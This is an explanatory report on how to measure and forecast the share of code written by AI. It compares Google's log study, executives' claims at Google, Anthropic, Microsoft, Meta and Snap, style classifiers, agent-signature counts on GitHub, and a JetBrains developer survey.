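# How much future software AI will write, compared with the earlier spread of IDEs and version control

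## How software is made and what counts as AI-written

AI coding tools are programs that write and edit source code. They use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. They became available to ordinary programmers in 2021 and 2022 as a form of autocomplete. Some large companies have since reported that models write much of their new code, and several firms that make the tools expect models to eventually write nearly all code.

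One way to test a forecast of how much software AI will write is to look at how earlier programming tools spread. Two of them, the integrated development environment (IDE) and version control, are now part of ordinary professional practice. But the comparison only works if everyone counts the same thing, and "AI-written" code is hard to count because of what happens to code between somebody wanting it and somebody using it.

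### One small change, from request to release

Suppose a shop's website rejects postcodes that contain a space. A customer complains, and someone on the team files an issue, which is an entry in a shared list of faults and tasks. A developer takes it on.

She opens the project in her IDE, a program that combines tools for editing, building and debugging code. It colours the code so that she can read it quickly, marks errors as she types, and lets her follow the running program to the point where the postcode fails. She edits the file that checks addresses and another that tests it.

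A version control system, most commonly Git, records every change to the code and lets several people work on it at once. The developer starts a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code unchanged. When the fix works, she records her edits as a commit with a short description ("accept spaces in postcodes"). *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the commit as the fundamental unit of version control, a set of related changes that the team can later reverse.

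Next she opens a pull request, a proposal to bring her branch into the main code. She does this on GitHub, a site owned by Microsoft where developers store code and work on it together. The team then uses inspection tools, which are programs and procedures that find faults by reading code without running it. One of these, a static analyser, automatically flags suspicious patterns. Other automatic checks build the program and run its tests. A colleague also reads the change and comments on one line, asking what happens to a postcode with two spaces. The developer adds another commit in reply, and the pull request updates automatically. GitHub lets a team block the merge until enough colleagues have approved it. Once they have, she merges the branch, but the customer cannot type her postcode until the team later packages the main code as a release, with a version number and a list of changes.

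Typing code is a small part of making software. Demirer and colleagues divide the process into levels, from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each level combines the output of the one below and takes some further checking and deciding. AI tools started at the lowest level and have moved up.

### Three generations of AI tools

**Autocomplete** came first. GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021 (GitHub, 2021) and launched it fully a year later. Copilot sat inside the IDE and suggested whole lines or entire functions as the developer typed. With a tool like this, the developer in the postcode story still finds the file, decides what to change and starts typing. She accepts or ignores each suggestion, then handles the commit, the pull request and the review herself. Accepted suggestions are short, averaging 62 characters at Google in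 March 2025 (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026, *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*). Even so, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) observed that with such suggestions "the code author increasingly becomes a reviewer".

After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, developers began using chatbots alongside autocomplete. They asked for code and pasted the answers into their files, which makes AI-written code harder to count.

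**Supervised agents** spread from early 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools and works towards a given goal. The model receives a task and replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run the tests. The surrounding software carries out the request, sometimes after asking the developer's permission, and adds the result to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. For example, a developer can type "checkout rejects postcodes with spaces, fix it and add a test". The agent will search the project, edit the code, add the test and run the tests. If a test fails, it will read the failure message and try again. When GitHub (2025) introduced its version, agent mode, it stressed that the tool could catch its own errors, and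 that it would suggest commands and ask the developer to run them.

The developer watches all this, interrupts when it goes wrong and approves the edits. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists the steps she still does herself when using an assistant in the IDE: creating the branch, writing commit messages, pushing the changes to the shared copy, opening and describing the pull request, and getting a review.

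**Agents that work alone** and return a pull request followed in mid-2025. On 16 May, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced an agent that works in its own isolated cloud environment, typically for between one and thirty minutes per task at launch. GitHub introduced its own agent on 19 May. The developer assigns the postcode issue to GitHub's agent as she would to a colleague. The agent finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and pushes its commits to a draft pull request, and GitHub then notifies her that there is something to review. She only has to describe the task at the start and judge the result at the end. OpenAI called manual review of all agent-written code "essential" before anyone integrates it. Agents have since gone further, and in June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described agents at the company that run code themselves and delegate hours of work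 to other agents.

The three generations overlap as products. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, can each run under close supervision or on their own, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two modes lies mostly in the size of the task and how closely the developer watches. Robbes and colleagues note that users who trust an agent can set it to accept every action automatically, so even an agent classed as supervised may run without supervision. The newer tools have not replaced the older ones, and one developer may use all three generations in an afternoon.

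Demirer and colleagues describe more precisely what the person still does. A tool *augments* a step when it makes the developer's own effort more productive. It *partly automates* a step when it produces the output but a person has to check it before it can be used. It *fully automates* a step when nobody needs to check. Autocomplete augments only the writing of lines. Supervised agents partly automate lines and files, and augment commits and pull requests. Agents that work alone partly or fully automate every step through the pull request. In this scheme, none of the tools yet takes over deciding on projects or making releases.

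### What "AI-written" means

From here on, AI-written code means code whose text a model generated, regardless of who requested, reviewed or edited it. This definition becomes less clear once a person edits the code.

Say a model drafts 100 lines of equal length. The developer rewrites 30 of them and deletes another 20. Eighty lines remain, 50 as the model wrote them and 30 that she changed. How much of the result did AI write?

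| Counting rule | Working | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the first draft | all 80 remaining lines began with the model | 100% |
| Lines that survive untouched | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |
| Text accepted, over text accepted plus text typed | 100 of 130, if she retyped the 30 lines in full | 77% |
| Characters in the final text | 65 of 80 lines' worth, if she changed half of each rewritten line | 81% |
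| A mark on the commit | one commit out of one, or none if she turned the mark off | 100% or 0% |
| The person in charge is the author | the developer directed the work | 0% |

None of these rules is silly, and most have a real counterpart.

Tabachnyk and colleagues at Google use a version of the third. Their "fraction of code written by ML" divides the characters that developers accept from AI suggestions by the sum of accepted, typed and pasted characters, leaving out very large pastes. It is a measure of activity at the keyboard, so the 20 deleted lines still count: the developer accepted them before she changed her mind. It is also very sensitive to the pasted text. Google's earlier formula, in Chandra and Tabachnyk's article, left pasted text out altogether. Tabachnyk and colleagues calculated the fraction both ways for the same four weeks, and it came out about two and a half times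 as high without the pastes. Nobody had written a line differently. (Code that a developer copies out of a chatbot window would presumably land among the pastes, on the human side of the ledger.)

The character-by-character rule needs authoring-time provenance, a log made as code is written that records which characters came from a person and which from a model. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) follow such a log at Google from editing to the version developers submit. This is the best method available, since software that tries to detect AI-written code after the fact performs poorly when the model or the setting changes. It still requires judgement when a person and a model have both worked on the same characters. Tran and colleagues set rules for such overlaps and also repeated their analysis without them. They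 pool autocomplete, chat and agents into one AI category, so their figures do not show whether AI completed a word or wrote a whole feature.

Outsiders have no such log and must rely on marks that AI tools leave. Many agents list themselves as co-author of a commit, but developers can turn this off, and autocomplete leaves no trace. Counts of marks in public code will therefore tend to miss a good deal of AI use. A single label also can't describe a change with mixed authorship, such as the pull request in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) that combines human-written scaffolding, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs.

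The last rule in the table concerns who is responsible for code. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) treats the person who directs the work as its author, however much of it an AI produced. The project follows a nuclear industry quality standard that requires someone other than the originator to verify each change. If the developer is the originator, a second person has to check her agent's work, which preserves the chain of responsibility. The rule seems sensible for assigning responsibility, but it is useless for measuring how far AI has spread because it always puts the AI-written share at zero.

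Estimates of AI's share also differ in which code they include in the total. Anthropic's stricter figure covers lines that its staff merge into production code, meaning code that runs in a product or service people use, and that the company can attribute to its model Claude. The looser estimates its leaders have given in public include scripts and experimental code. Even under the strict figure, people did not write all the lines that Anthropic cannot attribute to Claude, because some came from older, rule-based generators. Tran and colleagues exclude such generated files, along with code from outside suppliers, before their analysis. Two companies with identical habits could therefore publish quite different numbers, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) rightly warns that the best-known figures, from Google and Microsoft, "are not the same measurements".

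### New code, standing code and code that nobody read

Even with a perfect log, a forecast that AI "will write nearly all code" could refer to any of three quantities, which the following sections cover separately.

The *share of new code* is the fraction of code added in a period, say a month, that is AI-written. The *share of standing code* is the fraction of all code now in use that is AI-written, and it changes much more slowly. Suppose a company has 100 million lines of code, none of them AI-written, and adds 10 million a year without deleting any. If models write every new line from tomorrow, the share of new code jumps to 100% at once, but the share of standing code is 9% after a year (10 million out of 110 million) and reaches a third only after five years.

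Those numbers depend on the company's habits. If every new line replaced an old human-written one, models would have written half the standing code after five years. If the tools led the company to add five times as much code each year, the share would reach a third within a year. In a brand-new project, the two shares are nearly the same. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines Extractor, a program written entirely by AI, so no older human code dilutes the AI share.

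The remaining quantity is the *share of software that no person wrote or reviewed*. Models could write every line of a program and people could still read all of it before release, so a high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a high share of unreviewed software. People often confuse the two when a company announces that AI writes much of its new code. Models wrote every line of Extractor, for example, but that doesn't establish how much of it anyone read.

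It is hard to measure how much code people read. One measure is the review rate, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) defines as the share of pull requests with at least one formal review by a human other than the author. This rate can understate or overstate how much is read. A developer who watches an agent closely may read everything and leave no formal review, while a tired colleague can approve a thousand lines after a glance. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) argues that there is so much AI-generated code that thorough human review of all of it is unlikely. Some review is also automated now. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge.

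The definition of an author also affects whether a change counts as independently reviewed. If the shop's developer assigns the postcode issue to an agent and approves the pull request it returns, the change has had an independent human review only if the agent counts as the author. If the developer does, she has approved her own work and nobody else has looked at it. The distinction mattered less when every commit had a human author because, as *Agentic process evidence* points out, a colleague could ask that person what they did and why. After an agent's session ends, there may be nobody who can answer those questions.

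## What company records show about the share of AI-written code

Google is the best-documented company on this question. Its executives have announced the share of its code written by AI several times since 2024, and in August 2026 its researchers published a share measured from internal logs. The two groups count differently, so each set of figures can be used to check the other.

### Google's announcements

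In October 2024 Pichai (2024), Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. The share rose to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), Google's summary of news from its cloud conference. In October 2026 EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) repeated the April figure and noted that it covers only Google's own new code.

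None of these statements gives a unit. New code could mean characters, lines or whole changes, and the formula matters so much that Google's share once appeared to fall. Earlier in 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk wrote that AI completed about half of the characters in Google's code, roughly twice the share Pichai announced that autumn. Google's engineers surely did not halve their use of AI over the summer. Chandra and Tabachnyk's formula left out pasted text, and leaving it out can more than double the share. A change of formula would therefore explain the drop, though Pichai did not describe his.

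In February 2026, Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company Alphabet, said on an earnings call that coding agents write about 50% of "our code", according to Computer Weekly. This figure is just as hard to interpret. She may have been excluding autocomplete, in which case her 50% and the 75% from two months later measure different things. She may also have been repeating the autumn figure. Or the share may have risen by 25 points in about two months, which would be extremely fast for a company of Google's size.

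The phrase "approved by engineers" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an engineer pressed a key to accept a suggestion, or that an engineer reviewed a colleague's finished change. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, a newsletter issue about the 2024 announcement, interpreted the phrase in the second sense. It called the phrase more interesting than the percentage because it meant that a company with some of the heaviest automated testing in the industry still let no AI-written code into production without human review.

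### What Google's logs recorded

The study by Tran and colleagues is the most detailed public account of AI-written code at any company. It covers 3.52 million changes (roughly what other companies call pull requests) that Google's engineers submitted between 1 April 2025 and 1 April 2026.

The figures come from a Google log that records the source of each byte of code as it is written (in ordinary code, a byte is one character). If the final version of a change contains 400 logged bytes and 300 of them came from an agent, the change's AI share is 75%.

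Across Google's major languages, the AI share rose from 28.99% in April 2025 to 68.62% in March 2026. Tran and colleagues found that in C++, which Google uses where speed matters, the share of changes that were mostly AI-written rose from 27.65% to 59.69% over the same period.

Besides the rule-based output and suppliers' code mentioned earlier, the total omits parts of the codebase that bypass Google's standard process and any text whose origin the log did not capture. Suppose that 20 lines had no recorded origin for every 100 that did, and that AI wrote 69 of those 100. AI's true share would be 57.5% if people wrote all the unlogged lines, and 74% if models did. The real proportion of unlogged lines could be far smaller, but 68.62% is still the share of code with a known origin, not of everything Google ships.

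Machine learning teams reached 70.19%, and teams making consumer products and apps reached 67.45%. Growth was steady in some parts of the company and levelled off after an early rise in others. Google's total can therefore keep climbing for a while as slower teams catch up, even if growth has stopped in the teams that started early.

The logs and the announcements roughly agree. March's 68.62% and April's 75% are six points apart, with different and partly unknown rules behind them.

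### Counting lines and counting changes

Suppose a team submits five changes in a week. An AI agent wrote one, which is 900 lines long, and people wrote the other four, which are 25 lines each. AI wrote 900 of the 1,000 lines, or 90%, but one of the five changes, or 20%. A company could correctly publish either number as its share of AI-written code.

The example is extreme, but AI-written changes at Google also tend to be larger. The median AI-written C++ change touched 89 lines, and the median human one touched 33. AI changes also had a higher proportion of new lines, as opposed to edits of old ones. If every mostly-AI change in March 2026 had been 89 lines long and every other change 33, the mostly-AI changes would have made up 60% of the changes but about 80% of the lines. This estimate is rough, since medians don't reflect the few enormous changes that can dominate a total, but it is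 clear enough that AI's share was larger by lines than by changes.

This may also affect the study's main figure. Tran and colleagues describe their monthly figures as summaries of the AI share of each change. If they took a plain average, a three-line fix counts as much as a 3,000-line feature. That would explain why the overall AI share of C++ in the final month, 62.80%, is so close to the 59.69% of changes that were mostly AI-written. Weighting by lines would then give a higher share, perhaps nearer to Google's announced 75%.

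Line counts better measure how much text people no longer type, while change counts better measure how often AI does a piece of work. Neither measures how much work AI does, because a 900-line change might be a file of repetitive test data, and a 25-line change might have taken a week of searching for a bug.

### The quality of AI-written C++ at Google

If AI-written code costs more to review or to run, a company may not want the share to go higher. Tran and colleagues therefore followed the C++ changes through review and into production.

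Reviewers opened 1.92 times as many blocking threads on AI-written changes as on human-written ones. A blocking thread is a comment that the author has to resolve before submitting the change. AI-written changes also received 1.39 times as many comments in total and took 1.19 times as long to merge. Their builds, which automatically turn source code into a working program, failed about 1.3 times as often.

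Tran and colleagues present these ratios as unadjusted, so the ratios should be read cautiously as evidence against AI. The median AI change was 2.7 times as long as the median human one, and a longer change gives reviewers more to object to and a build more ways to fail. Reviewers quite possibly raised fewer blocking objections per line of AI code than per line of human code. Either way, the AI changes made extra work for their reviewers.

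After release, the comparison shifts in AI's favour on one measure. Teams reverted (withdrew) AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. Tran and colleagues conclude that automatic checks and human reviewers are catching the serious faults in time. But reverts only reflect problems bad enough for somebody to notice and undo, and code that works but wastes resources will usually stay in place.

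There was some waste of computing resources. By early 2026, the processor time used by mostly AI-written functions had grown to about 1.31 times its level at the start of the study, compared with 1.25 times for mostly human-written functions. Memory use had grown to nearly 1.36 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times. The study's headline 5–8% increase in computing resources comes from these gaps. It compares growth over a year between two groups of functions, so it does not mean that AI code needs 5–8% more computing power than human code to do the same job.

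Warnings from Google's static analysers help explain the waste. AI-written code had a 1.39 times higher rate of warnings about unnecessary copying. When a C++ program has finished with a large object in one place and needs it in another, it can move the object instead of copying it, which saves time and memory, but AI-written code often made a copy. It also contained about twice as many loops and used C++'s standard library much less, so it reimplemented operations that shared, carefully tuned code would have done faster. (The paper's figures for library use are inconsistent, since a table has a rate of about 0.4 times the human one and the text has 30–40% fewer calls.) Tran and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models lack knowledge of the company's internal code.

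Most kinds of warning showed no such gap. Needless copying and a group made up almost entirely of housekeeping faults in how files refer to one another accounted for 82% of the excess warnings in AI-written code. Warnings about correctness and safety were slightly less common in AI-written code, at 0.94 times the rate in human-written code.

The researchers then tested whether better instructions would help. They chose 50 functions that each had at least one of the efficiency warnings, deleted the body of each function, and asked a coding agent to write it again from a description of its inputs, outputs and purpose. The agent worked under three sets of instructions, with three runs of each:

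| Version | Warnings per function | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.28 | – |
| Agent, plain request | 1.26 | 0.294 |
| Agent, general feedback | 1.22 | 0.342 |
| Agent, feedback naming the specific faults | 1.12 | 0.385 |

Specific feedback cut warnings by 11.1% compared with the plain request. Tran and colleagues take this as evidence that the faults come from poor prompting and old default settings, not from limits on what the models can do. The efficiency score supports a more modest conclusion. A function scores 1 if the new version is more efficient than the original, 0.5 if they are equal and 0 if it is less efficient. Even with the best feedback the average was 0.385, so the agent's versions were less efficient more often than they were more efficient.

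The study is also limited because engineers chose which code to give to AI and which to write themselves, and the two kinds of task may differ in ways that no adjustment captures. It pools a year's worth of models, from early autocomplete to much later agents, and cannot separate their results, so some of the faults may belong mainly to models that Google no longer uses.

### Figures from other companies

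Anthropic has published the clearest definition of AI-written code after Google's. Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the share had passed 80% by May. That figure is a strict count of merged production lines, and Anthropic considers it conservative, partly because it cannot trace every line Claude wrote.

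Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If Claude writes 80% of the code engineers now merge, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times their entire 2024 output. If Claude writes 90%, the remainder is 0.8 times that output. Some of the remainder comes from older, rule-based generators, so nobody can tell from these figures whether Anthropic's engineers type about as much code as they used to or far less. Either way, much of the rise in Claude's share must come from code added on top of the old amount.

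The company's leaders had made looser claims. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code. That autumn he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when pressed said that it held on many teams, not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, concluded that he was wrong on the ordinary meaning of the claim. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company, and around 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included all useful code, even scripts run once and thrown away.

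Redwood Research had no access to Anthropic's logs, so its 50% figure is an informed guess based on public statements and private conversations with employees. But Anthropic has since confirmed the important part of the criticism by separating its strict figure from its leaders' looser estimates of 90% or more.

Some individual engineers report higher shares. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. Engineers at OpenAI gave similar accounts. The same article put Anthropic's company-wide share at 70–90%, so the experience of its most enthusiastic users is a poor guide to the average. Cherny is especially unlikely to be typical because he leads the team that makes the coding tool.

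Microsoft's best-known figure comes from its chief executive, Satya Nadella, who guessed at an event in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20–30% of the code in the company's repositories. Taken literally, this is a share of all existing code, which would be a much bigger claim than the same share of new code. "Software" could also include the rule-based generators that large companies have used for decades. He was probably speaking loosely about new code and AI, but the remark is too vague to compare with Google's figures.

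In 2026 Meta's target, which is not a measured result, was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) described Meta as aiming for levels similar to Google's 75%, but Meta could meet its target with a much lower share. If all engineers commit equal amounts of code, and 65% of them just reach the threshold while the rest use no AI, AI would be used for about 49% of the company's code. Using AI for a piece of code is also a weaker condition than having AI write it.

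Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, reported in spring 2026 that AI generated 65% of its new code. The figure is useful because Snap does not sell coding tools. It is close to Google's measured share that season, but Snap is a far smaller company and did not explain in comparable detail what it counts.

| Company and date | Share | What it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2024 | over 25% | new code, unit not stated | not stated |
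| Google, April 2026 | 75% | new code, unit not stated | not stated |
| Google, March 2026 (Tran and colleagues) | 68.62% | submitted code of known origin | full paper |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20–30% | code in its repositories | a guess |
| Anthropic, autumn 2025 (Redwood Research) | about 50% | merged lines | outside estimate |
| Anthropic, January 2026 (Nolan) | 70–90% | company-wide, unit not stated | not stated |
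| Anthropic, May 2026 | over 80% | merged lines traced to Claude | short definition |
| Snap, spring 2026 | 65% | new code | not stated |
| Meta, 2026 | 65% of engineers above 75% | code committed with AI's help | target only |

### How far to trust the figures

Most of these companies benefit from reporting a high share of AI-written code. Google gave its 75% figure in a passage that presents the company as "customer zero" for the products it sells to others. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's cloud revenue had grown 82% on strong demand for AI. Anthropic published its figure of over 80% while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Fortune (2026) noted, and coding is among its main products.

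*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, puts vendor publications in its lowest tier of trustworthiness and treats their claims as a signal of direction that needs support from other sources. That seems right as a default, but two executives' claims can be compared with other estimates. Google's announced share was about six points above what its researchers measured a month earlier, a gap that a difference in counting could easily produce. Amodei's 90% was about 40 points above Redwood Research's estimate for the same period. A written announcement with a stated date and fixed wording seems to deserve more trust than an answer in an interview.

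Incentives can raise the share of AI-written code even when a company reports it accurately. Google tied AI use to performance reviews in some cases as it spread AI tools beyond its engineering teams, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. An engineer who knows her manager is watching her AI use has a reason to ask an agent for a two-line fix that she could have typed in seconds. Redwood Research raised a similar worry about Anthropic, where staff may use Claude as much as they can to learn its abilities and test the product. The logs would count all of this as AI-written code, so the share would rise without AI saving much time.

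Companies that don't sell coding tools still have investors to consider. Snap's 65% share of AI-written code reportedly led it to change its hiring plans, and a high share is convenient to announce alongside a smaller workforce. Snap's agreement with Google is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if Snap had no stake in the figure.

The Google study deserves the most weight because it explains how it assigns authorship and reports several unfavorable results, including extra review work and growing computing costs. Google employees wrote it, however, and nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis because the logs, review records and production data are internal.

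## What public code and developer surveys show about the share

Google's logs cover only one company. To study other developers, researchers have trained software to recognise AI-written code, counted the marks that coding agents leave in published code, and surveyed developers about their own work. Their figures for late 2025 and 2026 range from about 18% to 54%, all below the 75% that Google announced in April 2026.

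### Recognising AI-written code by its style

The best-known estimate from public code comes from *Who is using AI to code?*, published in the journal Science by Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs, Xiangnan Feng and Frank Neffke. They built a classifier to judge whether a person or a model wrote a given function, or self-contained block of code, in the programming language Python.

To train the classifier, the team collected about 4,000 functions known to be written by people. Some came from GitHub projects in 2018, before AI coding tools reached ordinary programmers, and others came from standard sets of programming exercises. One language model then described what each function did, and another wrote a new function from the description. Because each human function was paired with an AI function that did the same job, the classifier had to learn differences in style, not subject. The team held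 back a fifth of the examples for testing. Given one AI function and one human function from that fifth, the classifier gave the AI function the higher score about 96% of the time.

They then ran it on more than 30 million Python contributions from roughly 160,000 developers on GitHub. They counted only functions in which a commit had changed over 80% of the lines, so the estimate excludes small fixes to old code. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary from the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, reports that the AI share in the United States rose from about 5% in 2022 to 29% at the end of 2024. France reached 24%, Germany 23%, India 20%, Russia 15% and China 12%. An earlier version of the study covered 80 million commits and put the United States at about 30% and China at 11.7%, so those two shares barely changed even though the sample shrank by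 more than half.

Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%. Experience here means years since a person's first recorded activity on GitHub, so a veteran programmer who joined GitHub recently counts as inexperienced.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier misses some AI-written functions and wrongly flags some human ones. Its *sensitivity* is the fraction of AI-written functions that it recognises, and its *specificity* is the fraction of human-written functions that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true AI share, the share that the classifier appears to find is:

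apparent share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The error rates in this example are illustrative, not the study's own. Suppose the classifier flags 30% of functions, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. If p is the true share written by AI, then 0.30 = 0.85p + 0.05(1 − p), which gives p = 0.25 ÷ 0.80, or 31%. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out here. If the specificity is only 0.90, the same 30% gives p = 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or 27%.

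Daniotti and colleagues make this correction, using error rates from examples whose authorship they knew, so their 29% already allows for mistakes. But the classifier may make more mistakes on real projects than it did on those examples. The AI examples came from three OpenAI models, while real developers also used other companies' models. The examples were also complete functions straight from a model, whereas a developer may accept half a function from autocomplete and rewrite the rest. *Can we tell when AI wrote that code?*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes detectors that struggle with ordinary open-source code after training only on algorithmic problems. One commercial detector caught only about a tenth of the AI-written samples disguised as human work.

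The true share would be higher if more AI code went undetected. If the sensitivity in the example fell to 0.70, with the specificity back at 0.95, the true share would be 38%. The specificity estimate could also be too high, because the team based it partly on code from 2018, and programmers who read AI-written code all day may have begun to write like it. A lower specificity would reduce the true share.

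False alarms matter most when AI-written code is rare. A classifier with a specificity of 0.95 wrongly flags 5% of functions in a project with no AI-written code, which is as large as the US estimate for 2022. The rise of 24 points since then is more reliable than the 2022 estimate itself, because a constant rate of false alarms would inflate the earlier and later estimates about equally.

### Counting the marks that agents leave

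Daniotti and colleagues' data end just before supervised agents spread. Because these agents often leave traces, Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of more than 50 of them, such as a co-author line in a commit, a typical branch name, or an instruction file that explains the project to an agent. About 12% of the projects contained instruction files, and commits showed agent use in roughly as many more. They estimated that 22.20% of projects had adopted agents by 21 February 2026, or 28.66% on a more generous count. By the end of May, their estimate had risen to between 31.63% and 38.23%.

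These are shares of projects, which can be far from the share of code. If 25 of 100 equally busy projects use an agent, each for a fifth of its commits, adoption is 25% but agents contribute to only 5% of all commits. Use varies much more among real projects. Robbes and colleagues found that a sizeable proportion of adopters use agents pervasively and that a few use them for nearly everything. Commits made with an agent's help were also larger than purely human ones, so agents' share of lines will exceed their share of commits. Young projects adopted agents more often, but large, mature projects did so about as often as small, immature ones, which counts against the suspicion that agents are used mainly in weekend experiments.

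Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts commits and pull requests directly. By 30 November 2026, its index had attributed 225.8 million of them on public GitHub to 22 agents, 83% to Claude Code. The total is hard to interpret because it combines counts that aren't comparable. OpenAI's Codex does not sign commits, so Amplifying counts its pull requests instead. Replit Agent saves a commit at every prompt. Claude Code has about 45 attributed commits for each pull request, while GitHub's agent has about two. A developer who changed tools could multiply her count without producing any more software.

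Of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests at the end of November, 17.8% carried an AI agent's mark. The sampling error is less than two percentage points either way, but the sample came from only two moments in time. In October, the share was 30.1% across public pull requests in 32 programming languages. It ranged from 16.3% in Vue, a tool for building web pages, to 42.6% in Swift, Apple's language for phone apps. Part of the gap between 17.8% and 30.1% may come from projects with no recognised programming language, which the October count would leave out.

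Amplifying's figures for trends are less reliable. The page updates automatically, and some of its weekly counts look broken. Pull requests from GitHub's own agent fall from 45,000 a week in December 2025 to 170, and those from Jules, Google's agent, fall to nine. A change in the signals Amplifying relies on is a much more likely explanation than nearly everyone abandoning both products. Codex likewise seemed to vanish from GitHub briefly in November 2025, when one of its signals disappeared.

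### What the marks miss and what they inflate

Marks also miss AI-written code besides autocomplete and the work of developers who turn signatures off. An agent's signature can disappear when a team squashes a branch, combining its commits into one before merging. Codex leaves no public trace when a developer runs it from the command line. The editor Cursor signed almost nothing before February 2026 and then began to sign about a million commits a month, so anyone plotting marked commits that spring would have mistaken a labelling decision for a surge in use. None of these counts includes the private repositories where companies do most of their work.

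Older searches relied on developers' own comments, which catch even less AI-written code. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments crediting one of four AI tools and found 82,413 files, probably a fraction of the real total, especially in commercial work. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) used 480 search phrases and ended up with 35,361 comments in Python and JavaScript from more than three years. By comparison, agents now sign millions of commits a month. The comment searches also produced false matches, including code by a person named Claude. While assembling 500 genuine examples by hand, the researchers had to throw out 173.

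Marks can also overstate how much useful work agents do. One mark counts a whole commit, however much of it a person rewrote, and doesn't show whether anyone used the code. Amplifying found that teams had merged about 91% of Claude Code's recent settled pull requests and 85% of Codex's, but only 68% of GitHub Copilot's. Even a merged change may belong to a hobby project with no users.

Merged code hasn't necessarily been read by a second person, either. Amplifying checked 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, all in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Only 44% had a review from a human other than the author. This is one of the few outside measurements relevant to how much software goes unreviewed, but it is weak evidence because the sample is small and someone may have read the code without leaving a formal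 review.

### Asking developers

Surveys can cover private code, which outsiders can't search, but they rely on developers' estimates of their own habits, and few developers keep count.

The largest recent survey comes from JetBrains, which makes IDEs and sells its own AI coding tools. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the company asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 what percentage of their work code from the previous month fell into each of three groups. On average, they put 47% in "fully generated by AI agents", 38% in "written by you with some AI assistance" and 27% in code written without AI.

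Those averages add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains used the midpoint of each. For example, a developer whose true split is 62% agents, 22% assisted and 16% manual would pick the ranges 61–80%, 21–40% and 1–20%. Their midpoints are 70.5%, 30.5% and 10.5%, which total 111.5%. JetBrains discarded answers that could not plausibly total 100% but did not correct for ordinary rounding. Scaled down to 100%, the averages become about 42% by agents, 34% assisted and 24% manual. This correction is rough, since the ranges may have inflated some answers more than others.

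The share also varies widely around the average. About 22% of developers reported that agents generated more than 80% of their code, while JetBrains classed 23% as manual coders, who write about three-quarters of their code by hand. Developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, languages common in web services, attributed 54–55% of their code to agents. C and C++ developers wrote 38% by hand. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), from the same survey, 90% of developers used agents at work at least weekly, yet agents generated only roughly half the code.

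Two of the results contradict the classifier study. At the end of 2024, China had the lowest AI share of the six countries that Daniotti and colleagues compared. By mid-2026, 32–35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea let agents write over 80% of their code, against about 16% in Europe and the UK. Wachs had suggested that new Chinese models such as DeepSeek might soon close the gap, and that may be what happened. But public Python on GitHub may also have been a poor guide to Chinese developers' AI use, since they needed workarounds to access American models. The reversal by experience is easier to explain, because a classifier would count both agent-written and AI-assisted code as AI-written. About a quarter of senior developers in the JetBrains survey hand nearly all their code to agents, a higher share than among juniors, who lean towards AI assistance.

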